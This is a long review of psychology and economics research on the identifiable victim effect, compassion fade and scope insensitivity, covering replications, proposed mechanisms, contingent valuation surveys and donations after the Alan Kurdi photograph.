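In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect. The average correlation between identification and helping was r = .05. For two groups of equal size, this converts to

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.10.

Researchers found the identifiable victim effect reliable mainly for single victims, and when the appeal resembled Rokia's, for example with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame and a request for money. The three largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

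Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same experiments in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. They found moderate signs of publication bias, which occurs when journals and researchers publish positive results and leave out the others. After they corrected for this bias, the average correlation fell to .002. The data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

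They also repeated the comparison between a named child and statistics, using imagined donations. The replication atlas's entry on Small and colleagues reports a partial eta squared of .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. In a two-group comparison, the top of that range corresponds to a d of about 0.11. The replication therefore rules out anything like the original gap between Rokia and the famine figures, but is compatible with the small average effect that Lee and Feeley found.

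In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's Study 2. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. About half of these were in groups that matched the original study's four. Participants read nearly the same story, with American names for the children, and imagined donating some of a $5 payment.

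| Average offer | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kogut and Ritov, Study 2 (shekels) | 52.9 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Majumder and colleagues (dollars) | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.70 |

The replication found no interaction between identification and the number of children. Identification lowered the average offer to one child by ten cents and raised the offer to eight by two cents, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect for a single child was d = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The "identified victim" effect*, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

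Västfjäll, who led the Swedish experiments on compassion fade, later worked on a much larger project that found weaker evidence that identifying a victim increases donations. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, report five studies of imagined donations with 7,996 people. In Study 1, Americans imagined that a kindergarten principal had asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Participants offered $64.20 if the request included a photograph of one of the girls and $72.64 if it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another version added that the girl was four-year-old Laura, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. These details changed participants' feelings but not the amount they offered.

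In a study about childhood cancer, people even offered less after reading a personal letter from parents than after reading a description of the hospital's work. The kindergarten studies are a limited test, however, because the money always went to all 20 children, even when the appeal featured only one. Small and colleagues instead compared an appeal for one girl with an appeal about a famine.

The evidence on group size looks stronger. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, pooled 95 independent samples with 13,259 people. When the group of victims was larger, people said they would help less and also gave less help. This does not contradict the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, which mostly examined whether identifying a victim increases help rather than whether help falls as the group grows. Unpublished experiments missing from the meta-analysis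 could still change the group-size result.

Since about 2018, some individual studies of group size have found a preference for helping one victim over many, and others have not. Majumder and colleagues list several that found no such preference, although they describe the list as incomplete. In one of these, people donated a larger share of their money when more children were affected. In another, three adults received more help than one.

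### What could explain the disagreement

One difference between the old and new experiments is that Small and colleagues collected dollar bills, while the two direct replications asked about imaginary gifts. But several of the original effects also came from imaginary gifts. In the Swedish experiments, the fade was larger with imagined money (30% to 37%) than with real money (12% to 14%). In the Jerusalem experiments, the drop from one identified child to eight was 43% with imagined money and 49% with real money. A 2022 study listed by Majumder and colleagues found that Swedish participants said they would give more to one person but did not do so. The Swedish results are the opposite of what we would expect if imagined money hid the effect.

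Vividness is another possible explanation. Gifts for the single child in Jerusalem clearly rose only with a photograph. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted their photographs to protect the children's identities, and a blurrier face may arouse less sympathy. But Small and Loewenstein found an effect with no description, and Moche and colleagues used photographs and stories that changed people's feelings without raising their donations. Vividness may matter for some appeals, but it cannot explain both of these results.

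The replications also recruited people online, who may read carelessly or rush, and that would weaken any effect. But people recruited this way evidently notice what an appeal contains. In Majumder and colleagues' extra conditions, participants gave an average of $2.80 to eight children described as American and $2.22 to eight described as Russian. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) repeated four earlier studies of bias in giving with 1,403 people from the same recruitment platform, who preferred charities with lower overheads (d = 0.70) and recipients from their own group (d = 0.52).

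The $5 limit is a better objection. Many participants in the American replication chose the maximum, and someone who would give $5 to one child could not offer more to eight. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit can hide an increase. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Small and colleagues used the same limit and found a $1.66 gap between donations for Rokia and donations in response to the famine figures.

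Selective publication explains more than any of these. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.10 and a researcher compares two groups of 30 people. The difference will be statistically significant only if the observed d reaches about 0.52. Most such experiments will therefore find nothing significant, and many may never be published. The few that reach significance will show an effect at least five times too large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10, the researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group.

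The groups in Jerusalem had between about 26 and 40 people, and those in the Swedish family study were about as small. When results are published selectively, experiments like these can produce an inflated average effect without any misconduct. This does not prove that every early result was a fluke, and sample size also limits what the replications can show. With about 230 people per group, Majumder and colleagues could easily have detected an effect of the original size but would probably have missed one of 0.10.

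The effect could also be real but limited to certain appeals, such as those with a photograph of a single poor child, as Lee and Feeley's conditions suggest. Donors may also respond differently now that charities have used such appeals for decades. These hypotheses are reasonable, but researchers chose them after seeing the results, so they need tests on new donors before anyone can use them to defend the general claim. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments as well as in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the results are known. That makes it harder to blame the failures on online surveys alone.

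### What can be relied on

The most dependable finding is that people who see only one appeal respond very little to the number of people in it. This holds even in studies where the better-known effects fail to appear. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered $2.75 to save one identified child and $2.72 to save eight, though either rescue required the same total. In Study 1 in Jerusalem, students offered 47 shekels for one unidentified child and 44 for eight, with no upper limit on what they could offer.

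The evidence is weaker that donations actually fall when there are several victims instead of one. Butts and colleagues' pooled result supports it, and the Swedish experiments found a modest decline with real money, but some larger studies have found none. It is reasonable to expect compassion fade in some settings, but not to assume that a second child will always reduce donations.

A fair estimate of the average effect of identifying a victim is between zero and d = 0.10. A charity that replaces its statistics with one child's story should not expect its income to more than double, despite what Study 1 of Small and colleagues might suggest. Effects of 0.6 or 0.7 describe a few small groups of students, so they would be a poor benchmark for human behaviour in general.

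The claim that teaching people about the bias makes them less generous also rests on small samples, since Study 1 had about 30 people in each group. It has some independent support. According to Moche and colleagues, an earlier study led by Moche found that encouraging people to deliberate reduced gifts to a single identified victim without increasing gifts to many victims. But when donors don't favor the identified victim, as in the large replications, there is no difference in giving for such teaching to reduce.

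Another method, *unit asking*, is to ask people how much they would give to one person before asking how much they would give to the whole group. In the kindergarten study, people who first named an amount for one child offered $89.92 for all 20, compared with $47.09 from those asked only about the group. The donations were hypothetical, and people still did not value 20 children at 20 times the value of one. But the extra question nearly doubled the amount offered to the group, whereas the lesson about bias had only reduced what people gave to Rokia.

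## Experiments on why feeling does not grow with numbers

Psychologists have proposed five main reasons why people respond so little to the number of victims. People may find it hard to picture a crowd. They may judge by feelings that are not sensitive to number. They may hold back feelings that would distress them or cost them money. They may expect a gift to a large group to achieve less and to feel less satisfying. Or a crowd may seem more distant than one person. An AI system might share some of these causes and lack others, so it matters which ones explain the effect.

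The five explanations account for different effects. Difficulty in picturing a crowd could make feeling weaken as the number of people rises, whereas insensitivity to number would keep it level. Distance might explain only why people respond more to a named person than to an unnamed one.

Much of the evidence comes from *mediation analysis*. Researchers measure something that might link the appeal to the gift, such as the donor's sympathy, and check whether the difference in gifts between appeals disappears once they adjust for it. This cannot show whether the sympathy or the gift came first, because giving generously may itself make people report warmer feelings. In one study by Moche and colleagues, the amount people offered also depended on whether they answered the questions about emotion before or after the question about money. Experiments that change the supposed cause are therefore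 more informative.

### Attention and imagery

Paul Slovic, a co-author of both the Rokia and the Swedish experiments, attributes the problem to limited attention. In his model, attention to a victim produces mental images, the images produce feeling, and the feeling moves people to help. A reader can concentrate on one child and imagine her life, but has less attention for each child in a group. In an experiment by Stephan Dickert and Slovic, cited by Västfjäll and colleagues, people felt more sympathy for a child they were looking at than for one they had to remember. They felt less sympathy for a child when other children were in view.

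If this is right, feeling should weaken as soon as a second child appears. In their Study 2, Västfjäll and colleagues tested this without relying only on what people said they felt. They recorded electrical activity in a cheek muscle used in smiling and a brow muscle used in frowning while students decided how much to give to one, two or eight children. For each picture, they averaged the activity over the eight seconds after it appeared and subtracted the activity in the second before.

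| | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smile muscle (standardised units) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Frown muscle (standardised units) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Average gift (kronor) | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |

Activity in the smile muscle fell as the number of children rose, while activity in the frown muscle showed no significant trend. Students whose smile muscle was more active gave more to a single child (r = 0.44), but the correlation was weaker for two children (0.26) and indistinguishable from zero for eight. Once the researchers adjusted for smile-muscle activity, the number of children no longer predicted how much students gave.

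Students probably did not fake these tiny movements to look generous, but it is unclear why they smiled. Västfjäll and colleagues say the reason could be tenderness toward the child or the expected pleasure of giving. Smile activity also fell earlier than gifts did. About nine-tenths of its fall came with the second child, whereas more than half of the fall in gifts came between two children and eight.

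Brain imaging also suggests that pleasant feelings encourage giving. In *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Genevsky, Västfjäll and colleagues (2013) compared donation requests showing photographs of orphans with requests showing only silhouettes. The photographs produced more activity in many brain regions that process faces and emotion. But only activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, predicted larger donations and could statistically account for the photographs' effect on giving. Genevsky and colleagues conclude that a photograph creates positive arousal, which then encourages giving. However, their experiment did not vary the number of people in need.

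The same limit applies to a newer study by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *The neural mechanisms of identifiable victim effect in prosocial decision-making*. They scanned 31 young adults in Shenzhen who were deciding whether to help patients from a Chinese crowdfunding site. In each round, participants saw two cards, each representing a patient, and one card turned over to show details such as age and gender. A random draw then picked which patient they could help. They gave an average of 5.43 units out of 10 to patients they had read about and 4.35 to patients whose card had stayed covered. The difference was similar when they helped by squeezing a hand gripper instead of paying.

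The temporoparietal junction, a region involved in working out what others think and feel, was more active when the patient was unknown. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had to work harder to imagine someone they knew nothing about. They had also expected regions linked to shared feeling to respond more strongly to known patients. They did not find this when they searched the whole brain, but when they looked more closely at three such regions, they found it consistently in one, the left insula. These results somewhat support the idea that details make a person easier to imagine, but give much less support to the idea that details make people share the person's pain.

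Another prediction is that people will feel more for a group if they can see it as a single thing. As we saw, Swedish students offered as much to a family of eight as to one child, and much less to eight unrelated children. They also felt better about helping the family. But they rated the family's need higher too, at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the unrelated children. They may have given more because eight children in one household sounded like a worse emergency.

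Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) present the greatest difficulty for this explanation in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. They point out that the appeals about Rokia and the famine differed in more than the number of people. Only Rokia's had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help, and the famine appeal covered adults as well as children. They therefore gave 1,085 Americans nearly identical stories about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", each with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Neither the number of girls nor the image significantly changed people's feelings or how much of a possible lottery prize they said they would give.

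In their other study, 924 people read about one poor single mother, five, millions, or millions with one as an example. Again, feelings and donations did not differ. Hart and colleagues did not measure what people pictured, so some who saw no photograph may have imagined a child anyway. But when Moche and colleagues added mental imagery to a child's picture, this also raised emotion without raising the amount people offered. Vivid images evidently change what people feel at least sometimes, but it is less clear that this is why people give so little weight to numbers.

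### Judging by feeling instead of calculation

A person might picture four animals clearly and still value them no more than one. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish between valuing something by how one feels about it and calculating its value from the quantity. They found that people who relied on feeling responded to whether something was there at all but largely ignored how much of it there was, while people who relied on calculation responded more steadily to quantity.

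Suppose that saving any pandas at all feels worth $10, while calculation values each panda at $3 (both figures are invented). If w is the weight a donor puts on feeling, the value of saving n pandas, for n of at least one, is

V(n) = 10w + 3n(1 − w).

A donor who only calculates (w = 0) values one panda at $3 and four at $12. A donor who relies only on feeling (w = 1) values one panda or four at $10, and a donor who relies mostly on feeling (w = 0.9) values one at $9.30 and four at $10.20. When feeling dominates, the value hardly grows with the number of pandas, but it never falls, so this explanation fits scope insensitivity but cannot explain compassion fade.

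In the panda experiment, people who saw photographs of the animals gave about the same for four pandas as for one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that the experiment showed four pandas by repeating one photograph four times. Participants may not have noticed that these were meant to be four different animals. If so, the result could come from inattention rather than from how people value four pandas compared with one.

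*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* proposes that feelings ignore quantity because they rank things but do not measure them. A donor can feel that saving four pandas is better than saving one without feeling how much better. In separate evaluation, a donor sees only one rescue and has nothing to rank it against. We would therefore expect people who compare both options to prefer saving four, but not to value it four times as much as saving one.

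The other prediction is that people who calculate should respond more to numbers. The evidence is mixed. When Small and colleagues had people do sums before reading an appeal, gifts to Rokia fell but gifts for the millions did not rise. Working out how far an object travels may make people less emotional without leading them to take the number of hungry children into account. Unit asking, which directs the calculation at the children, did increase offers to the group. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes a 2010 study by Friedrich and McGuire in which only people who scored low on a measure of rational thinking style gave less help as numbers grew, which fits the prediction but is only a correlation.

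Unlike the other explanations, this one applies to anything people value, so it doesn't assume anything special about compassion. It also fits large studies of giving, which mostly find that giving changes little with the number of victims.

### Avoiding feelings that could be costly

People may be able to feel a great deal for a crowd but prefer not to. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) argue that people expect mass suffering to overwhelm them or cost them money, so they stop the emotion before it develops. In earlier research, people who expected helping to require a large commitment chose to hear a less moving version of an appeal. Cameron and Payne also noticed that 15 of 22 studies showing a fall in compassion had asked participants for a donation.

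They first checked that helping a group seems more expensive than helping one person. Sixty-one students in North Carolina read about either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan, and rated the cost of helping on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

This explanation predicts that compassion will fall as numbers rise only when people have a reason to avoid feeling it, are good at controlling their emotions, and are trying to control them. None of these conditions should matter much if a crowd simply fails to arouse emotion.

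Experiment 1 varied the proposed reason for avoiding compassion, which was the expectation of being asked for money. Each of the 120 students saw either one child or eight, with names, ages and photographs. The experimenters told half the students that they would later rate their emotions and say how much they would donate, and told the rest only about the emotion ratings. Students who expected no request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected a request felt slightly less for eight than for one, but not significantly so (p = 0.28). Expecting a request therefore removed the increase but did not produce a reliable decrease. The effect of the number of children did differ between the two groups (p = 0.03), as the explanation requires.

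Experiment 2 tested whether the response to larger numbers depends on skill at regulating emotions. Sixty students moved a sliding scale for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. All expected to be asked about donating. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire on how hard they find it to manage their emotions. Among skilled regulators, those who saw more children were less upset, while unskilled regulators showed no significant difference. Skilled and unskilled regulators diverged clearly only after about 30 seconds. Distress about the larger groups did not rise and then fall, so Cameron and Payne conclude that skilled regulators prevented the feeling rather than suppressing it afterwards.

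In Experiment 3, the experimenters told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Students told to stay detached became more upset over the minute if they saw one child but not if they saw eight. Among those told to feel, emotion rose at about the same rate for one child and for eight. This is the best of the three tests because the experimenters directly changed how students regulated their emotions. The evidence is still mixed, because among students who saw eight children, the instruction to stay detached did not significantly lower emotion compared with the instruction to feel.

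Avoidance might make feeling fall as the number of people in need grows, but something else has to keep it from rising when people are not avoiding emotion. Cameron and Payne pooled all the conditions in which they expected no fall, such as when students did not expect a request or were letting themselves feel. The difference between one child and eight was close to zero (an effect of −0.08, against 0.79 where they did expect a fall). So even when students lacked the motive or the means to avoid emotion, eight children on average aroused about as much feeling as one.

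*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated Cameron and Payne's Experiment 1 online with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. Its co-authors included Slovic and Västfjäll, who had developed the rival explanation based on attention. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had heard about a donation. There was no sign of the difference that Cameron and Payne had found between these two conditions (p = 0.91). The increase in compassion was modest, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.29.

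Hagman and colleagues also asked participants whether they had expected a request for money. Of those who had been told about one, 67% said yes. So did 59% of those who had not, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with a request. The instruction changed expectations by only eight percentage points, so it could hardly test a theory about expectations. The researchers therefore compared participants who had expected a request with those who had not, regardless of their instructions. Those who had expected one felt more compassion, not less, and both groups felt more for eight children. But participants were not randomly assigned to expect a request, and people who care more may be more likely to think about giving.

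A short version of the questionnaire on emotional control also gave no support for avoidance, because in an analysis of about 440 participants, skill at controlling emotions did not change how people responded to the number of children. Hagman and colleagues say, reasonably, that their results do not rule out avoidance. Their participants showed no fall in compassion, so the study cannot show what causes one when it happens, and it did not repeat the instruction to stay detached. But the experiment that people cite most often for avoidance no longer gives it much support.

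The facial measurements also count against avoidance, but not decisively. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that if people were escaping distress, negative feelings should explain their smaller gifts, but only the loss of positive feelings did. Cameron and Payne could reply that someone who prevents distress at the start will have none to measure. That reply would be stronger if people looked calm when they saw larger groups, but Hagman and colleagues' participants reported a worse mood after seeing eight children than after seeing one.

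### Expected impact and the pleasure of giving

Donors may also give less to a large group because they expect the gift to change little or giving it to feel less good. *Helping one or helping many?*, the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, compared these two explanations with a third, that donors feel less concern for the victims. People who faced a larger group expected helping to feel less good and to have less impact, but group size had no significant effect on their empathic concern.

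This is hard to reconcile with two of the other explanations. If people could not feel for a crowd, or stopped themselves from doing so, their concern should fall as the crowd grows. Butts and colleagues suggest that expected pleasure and perceived impact influence concern, which in turn influences helping. They inferred this order from correlations across many studies, so an experiment would need to confirm it.

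One experiment isolates impact fairly well. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, 181 American students read that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of wood storks, and that local groups wanted to rebuild 450 of them. Some read that the population was 1,100 storks, and others that it was 25,000. Both versions proposed the same work, so difficulty in picturing more beneficiaries cannot explain a difference. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists said they would give $14.46 when the population was small and $9.49 when it was large. The project apparently seemed less worthwhile to them when it would help a smaller share of the birds.

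Hart and colleagues describe a related possibility, that thinking about everyone who will remain in need feels bad enough to discourage people from helping anyone. Both ideas imply that people would respond better if a charity presented a large problem as a series of smaller ones that a donor could solve. Both also predict psychophysical numbing, which, as we saw, appears with some forms of the question and reverses with others.

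Other studies give less support to the idea that people give less to larger groups because they think their help will matter less. In Västfjäll and colleagues' Study 1a, students thought a gift to two children was slightly less likely to make a real difference than a gift to one (4.1 against 4.4 on a five-point scale). But their feelings about donating, not this belief, accounted for the smaller gifts. In Cameron and Payne's Experiment 1, the number of children had no significant effect on whether students thought their help would matter, although with about 30 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

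Expected pleasure has more support than impact, and it could also explain the results from the smile muscle and the nucleus accumbens. But the same measurements also support the explanation based on attention. Västfjäll and colleagues asked students how positive they felt about donating, and the answers could reflect warmth toward a child or satisfaction with the gift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how rewarding donors expect a gift to be without changing the pictures or the children.

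Different effects may well have different causes. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, propose that identifying victims and changing their number affect people through different thoughts and feelings. The title of a 2015 paper by Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström attributes the identifiable victim effect to emotional reactions, the preference for helping a high proportion of those in need to perceived impact, and the preference for one's own group to a sense of responsibility.

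### Social distance and group membership

People generally help those close to them before those far away, and a crowd may seem further away than a named person. If distance reduces feeling, identifying a victim should matter more when the victim is distant than when the victim is close.

*How far is the suffering?* (Kogut, Ritov and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how distance relates to willingness to help. In the first, conducted in August 2016, a week after an earthquake in central Italy killed 297 people, researchers asked 135 current and former students of the University of Padua whether they would donate to Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, or to young people in the same position. Students who felt farther from the earthquake area were less willing to help the unnamed victims, but willingness to help Giovanni did not depend on how far away students felt. Their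 actual distance in kilometres made no difference in either case.

In the second study, the researchers varied distance by describing a sick child as coming from the participant's neighbourhood, town or country, and they found the same pattern. In the third study, 214 Israeli students could donate real money to help a seriously ill student. The identified version added only the student's initials.

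| Average gift (shekels) | Same department | Same university | Same country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No initials | 8.18 | 7.46 | 5.78 |
| Initials | 7.88 | 7.89 | 8.60 |

Gifts fell with distance only when the student was unidentified. This pattern supports the prediction, but only narrowly, because Kogut and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the result in the third study would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard in a two-sided test.

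Participants also rated how close they felt to the ill student, and the initials had no significant effect on these ratings. Identifying the student seems to have stopped distance from affecting gifts without making participants feel any closer to the student. Felt responsibility fell with distance whether or not the student had initials, so it does not explain the pattern in gifts either. Sadness and distress followed the same pattern as the gifts, but participants reported these feelings only after deciding what to give.

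Distance therefore seems to affect when identification matters, but we learn little from it about the effect of the number of people in need. In the second and third studies, only one person needed help. Distance also seems unlikely to explain why Swedish students gave less when Moussa joined Rokia, since both children were equally far away.

Studies of how group membership affects helping have had mixed results. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes a 2007 study in which Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to one victim than to several only if the victims belonged to their own group. In 2011 the same researchers studied groups in conflict and found that identifying a victim increased help for someone from the other side but reduced it for someone from the participant's own side. These results may not contradict each other, because the earlier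 study varied the number of victims and the later one varied whether the victim was identified. But together they do not give a simple rule for who will receive less help as the number of victims rises.

Studies of animals offer another test, if people who care little about the environment regard animals as outsiders. In the study of wood storks, students who called themselves environmentalists gave about the same whether the population was small or large ($18.08 and $19.00). In a second experiment, 212 students read about either one polar bear with a name or all the world's polar bears. Non-environmentalists offered less for the whole population than for the one bear, while environmentalists offered similar amounts for each. The difference could be due to group membership, or people who have already thought about a problem may rely less on how an appeal makes them feel.

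Hart and colleagues' study of single mothers suggests that group membership changes how much people help overall, but not how they respond to numbers. Their American participants reported more feeling for poor mothers in the United States than for those in Kenya, and were more willing to volunteer for the American mothers. The mothers' country made no difference to whether participants responded more to one mother, five or millions.

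| Cause | What it could explain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and imagery | Weaker feeling as soon as there is a second victim; stronger feeling for a visible face | Moderate for feeling, weak for giving |
| Judging by feeling | A level response to numbers, for lives and for other things | Moderate; the best fit with the level response in large studies |
| Avoiding costly feelings | A fall in compassion when people expect to pay | Weak; the main experiment failed to replicate |
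| Expected pleasure of giving | Smaller gifts to larger groups without less concern for them | Moderate, but mostly from correlations |
| Perceived impact | Less help when many others will remain in need | Mixed |
| Distance and group membership | Whom people help, and when identification matters | Weak as a cause of neglecting numbers |

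## Surveys and records of real giving

Evidence from outside the laboratory on how people respond to numbers comes from surveys and records of giving. Economists have asked thousands of people what they would pay to prevent environmental damage, because courts and governments use the answers. Charities and aid agencies keep records of how much people and governments gave when a war or disaster was in the news.

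### Pricing the birds

A *contingent valuation* survey asks people how much they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as a cleaner lake. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to use such a survey to price the damage, including the loss to people who would never visit Alaska, so it paid economists to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) report the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

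Shoppers in two malls near Atlanta read that migrating waterfowl were dying in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, and that new rules could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise the price of oil products. Each shopper read that the nets would save either about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

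| Birds saved each year | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average offer | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Middle offer (median) | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Average offer per bird (cents) | 4 | 0.39 | 0.044 |

The question stated how many birds would be saved, not just how many were in danger, so we cannot excuse the equal offers as we could a donor's equal gifts of $5. Individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, which makes the averages imprecise. They are compatible with a true increase of up to about $37 from the smallest number of birds to the largest, but that is an increase of less than 50% for 100 times as many birds. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass the test.

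In 1999 the psychologists Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade explained the result as "valuation by prototype". The story about the ponds probably brings to mind a picture of a typical case, such as an exhausted bird covered in oil. People consider how bad the picture makes them feel and turn that feeling into a dollar amount. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the offers are too. Hsee and Rottenstreich tested a similar idea with pandas, but Kahneman and colleagues apply theirs to many other judgments. For example, people who look back on a painful medical procedure largely ignore how long it lasted.

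They acknowledge that people who see several quantities do take size into account, but as a separate consideration. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Ritov, people read about falling populations of various animals and said how much of a $40 contribution they would redirect to each. A steeper fall raised contributions by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people were valuing each animal, a steeper fall should have mattered more for the species they liked best.

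### The economists' reply

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that people ignore quantity in poorly designed surveys, not in surveys generally. He lists over 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and the amount significantly affected the values they gave. By contrast, shoppers filled in the bird survey by themselves, and it described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the 8.5 million on their migration route. A shopper who paid more attention to the percentages than to the numbers of birds would have seen three tiny shares.

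Early trials of the questionnaires suggest another explanation. Desvousges and colleagues noticed that many people guessed what a programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. Covering a pond costs the same however many birds land in it, so anyone who offered a fair share of the cost would give the same answer in all three versions. The researchers added wording to discourage this, but some shoppers may have done it anyway.

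Carson also found a small effect of number in the bird survey itself. After removing extreme answers, he fitted the line

W = 47.48 + 8.48p,

where W is the offer in dollars and p is the percentage of the birds saved. The slope is statistically significant. But on this line, saving 2% of the birds is worth about $64 and saving almost none is worth about $48, so the offer rises by only a third when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. Carson concedes that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick survey in a shopping mall should count this one against his side.

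His list has a weakness too, because a larger programme often includes different things and not just more of the same. In one of the studies, people offered more to restore four species near Los Angeles than to restore two. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the smaller programme covered two obscure fish, while the larger one added bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more because they cared more about those birds than about the fish, rather than because the programme covered more species.

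The same objection applies to a much more careful survey after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Interviewers visited 3,656 American adults and asked whether they would vote for a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. Some heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about injured dolphins, corals and young sea turtles. More people voted for the tax after hearing the longer list, at each of the five tax amounts. The estimated minimum value per household rose from $136 to $153. But adding dolphins changes what people picture as well as the amount of harm, so the increase may not be a response to the amount alone.

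People may also value a larger quantity less because it would do harm or because they doubt it can be achieved. Carson describes a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first two rises highly but the third much less, because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. In another survey, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could save them all. The lower offers may reflect this reasonable doubt rather than compassion fade.

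### How much more people should pay

Economists have since begun to ask whether offers rise enough, and not only whether they rise at all. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, recommend a measure called *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in the offer for each 1% change in the quantity. We can estimate it from two versions of a survey as

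e = ln(W₂ ÷ W₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ ÷ Q₁),

where Q is the quantity and W is the average offer. If e is 1, doubling the quantity doubles the offer, and if e is 0, it makes no difference. The first four rows below apply this formula to results that Kahneman and colleagues cite. The last is from a preregistered experiment by Chung (2025), who showed people the Amazon rainforest on video or in virtual reality and asked what they would pay to protect 20% or 50% of it.

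| What people valued | Quantity multiplied by | Offer multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Risk from drinking water | 600 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Amazon rainforest protected | 2.5 | about 1.7 | 0.58 |

The estimates depend partly on what people think they are counting. In another wilderness survey, which Carson reanalysed, people offered about $29 to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57. The elasticity is 0.25 if we count areas but 0.44 if we count acres, because the one area contained about a tenth of the land.

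Economists disagree about how high the elasticity should be. Lopes and Kipperberg cite proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and anything reliably above zero. If people would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds, they would pay $800 to save 200,000 with an elasticity of 0.5, and about $200 with an elasticity of 0.2. An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, because a household has other uses for its money and may care less about each additional bird when millions remain. The elasticity in the bird survey is well below 0.2, while Chung's is above 0.5.

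Chung's result also shows that vivid pictures don't always make people ignore quantity. But the people in that experiment were valuing land, and the larger area was only about 2.5 times the size of the smaller one. We can't assume that the same presentation would make people distinguish between 2,000 and 200,000 victims.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, a photographer took a picture of Alan Kurdi, a young Syrian boy, lying dead on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw it on social media, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people, and monitoring groups had been publishing the rising death toll for years.

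The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees four weeks before the photograph appeared, so its records show what people gave before and after. These figures leave out single gifts over a million kronor.

| Period | Average given per day (kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
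| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

By the sixth week, the daily amount was no longer significantly higher than before the photograph. The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold in the first week and returned to its earlier level after about five weeks. Since the number of gifts rose more than the total amount given, the average gift must have become smaller. Worldwide Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" also jumped, then declined over the following weeks but stayed above their August level.

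The size and timing of the jump in donations leave little doubt that the photograph and the coverage around it caused most of the increase. Refugees had needed help just as badly in August. This is strong evidence that salience affects giving, but we can learn little from it about whether people neglect numbers. The fund helped refugees in general, so donors never had to choose between one child and many. Someone who cared equally about every refugee, but hadn't been thinking about Syria, would also have started giving when the photograph appeared. To test the effect of number, we would need to know what people would have given after an equally striking photograph of ten children.

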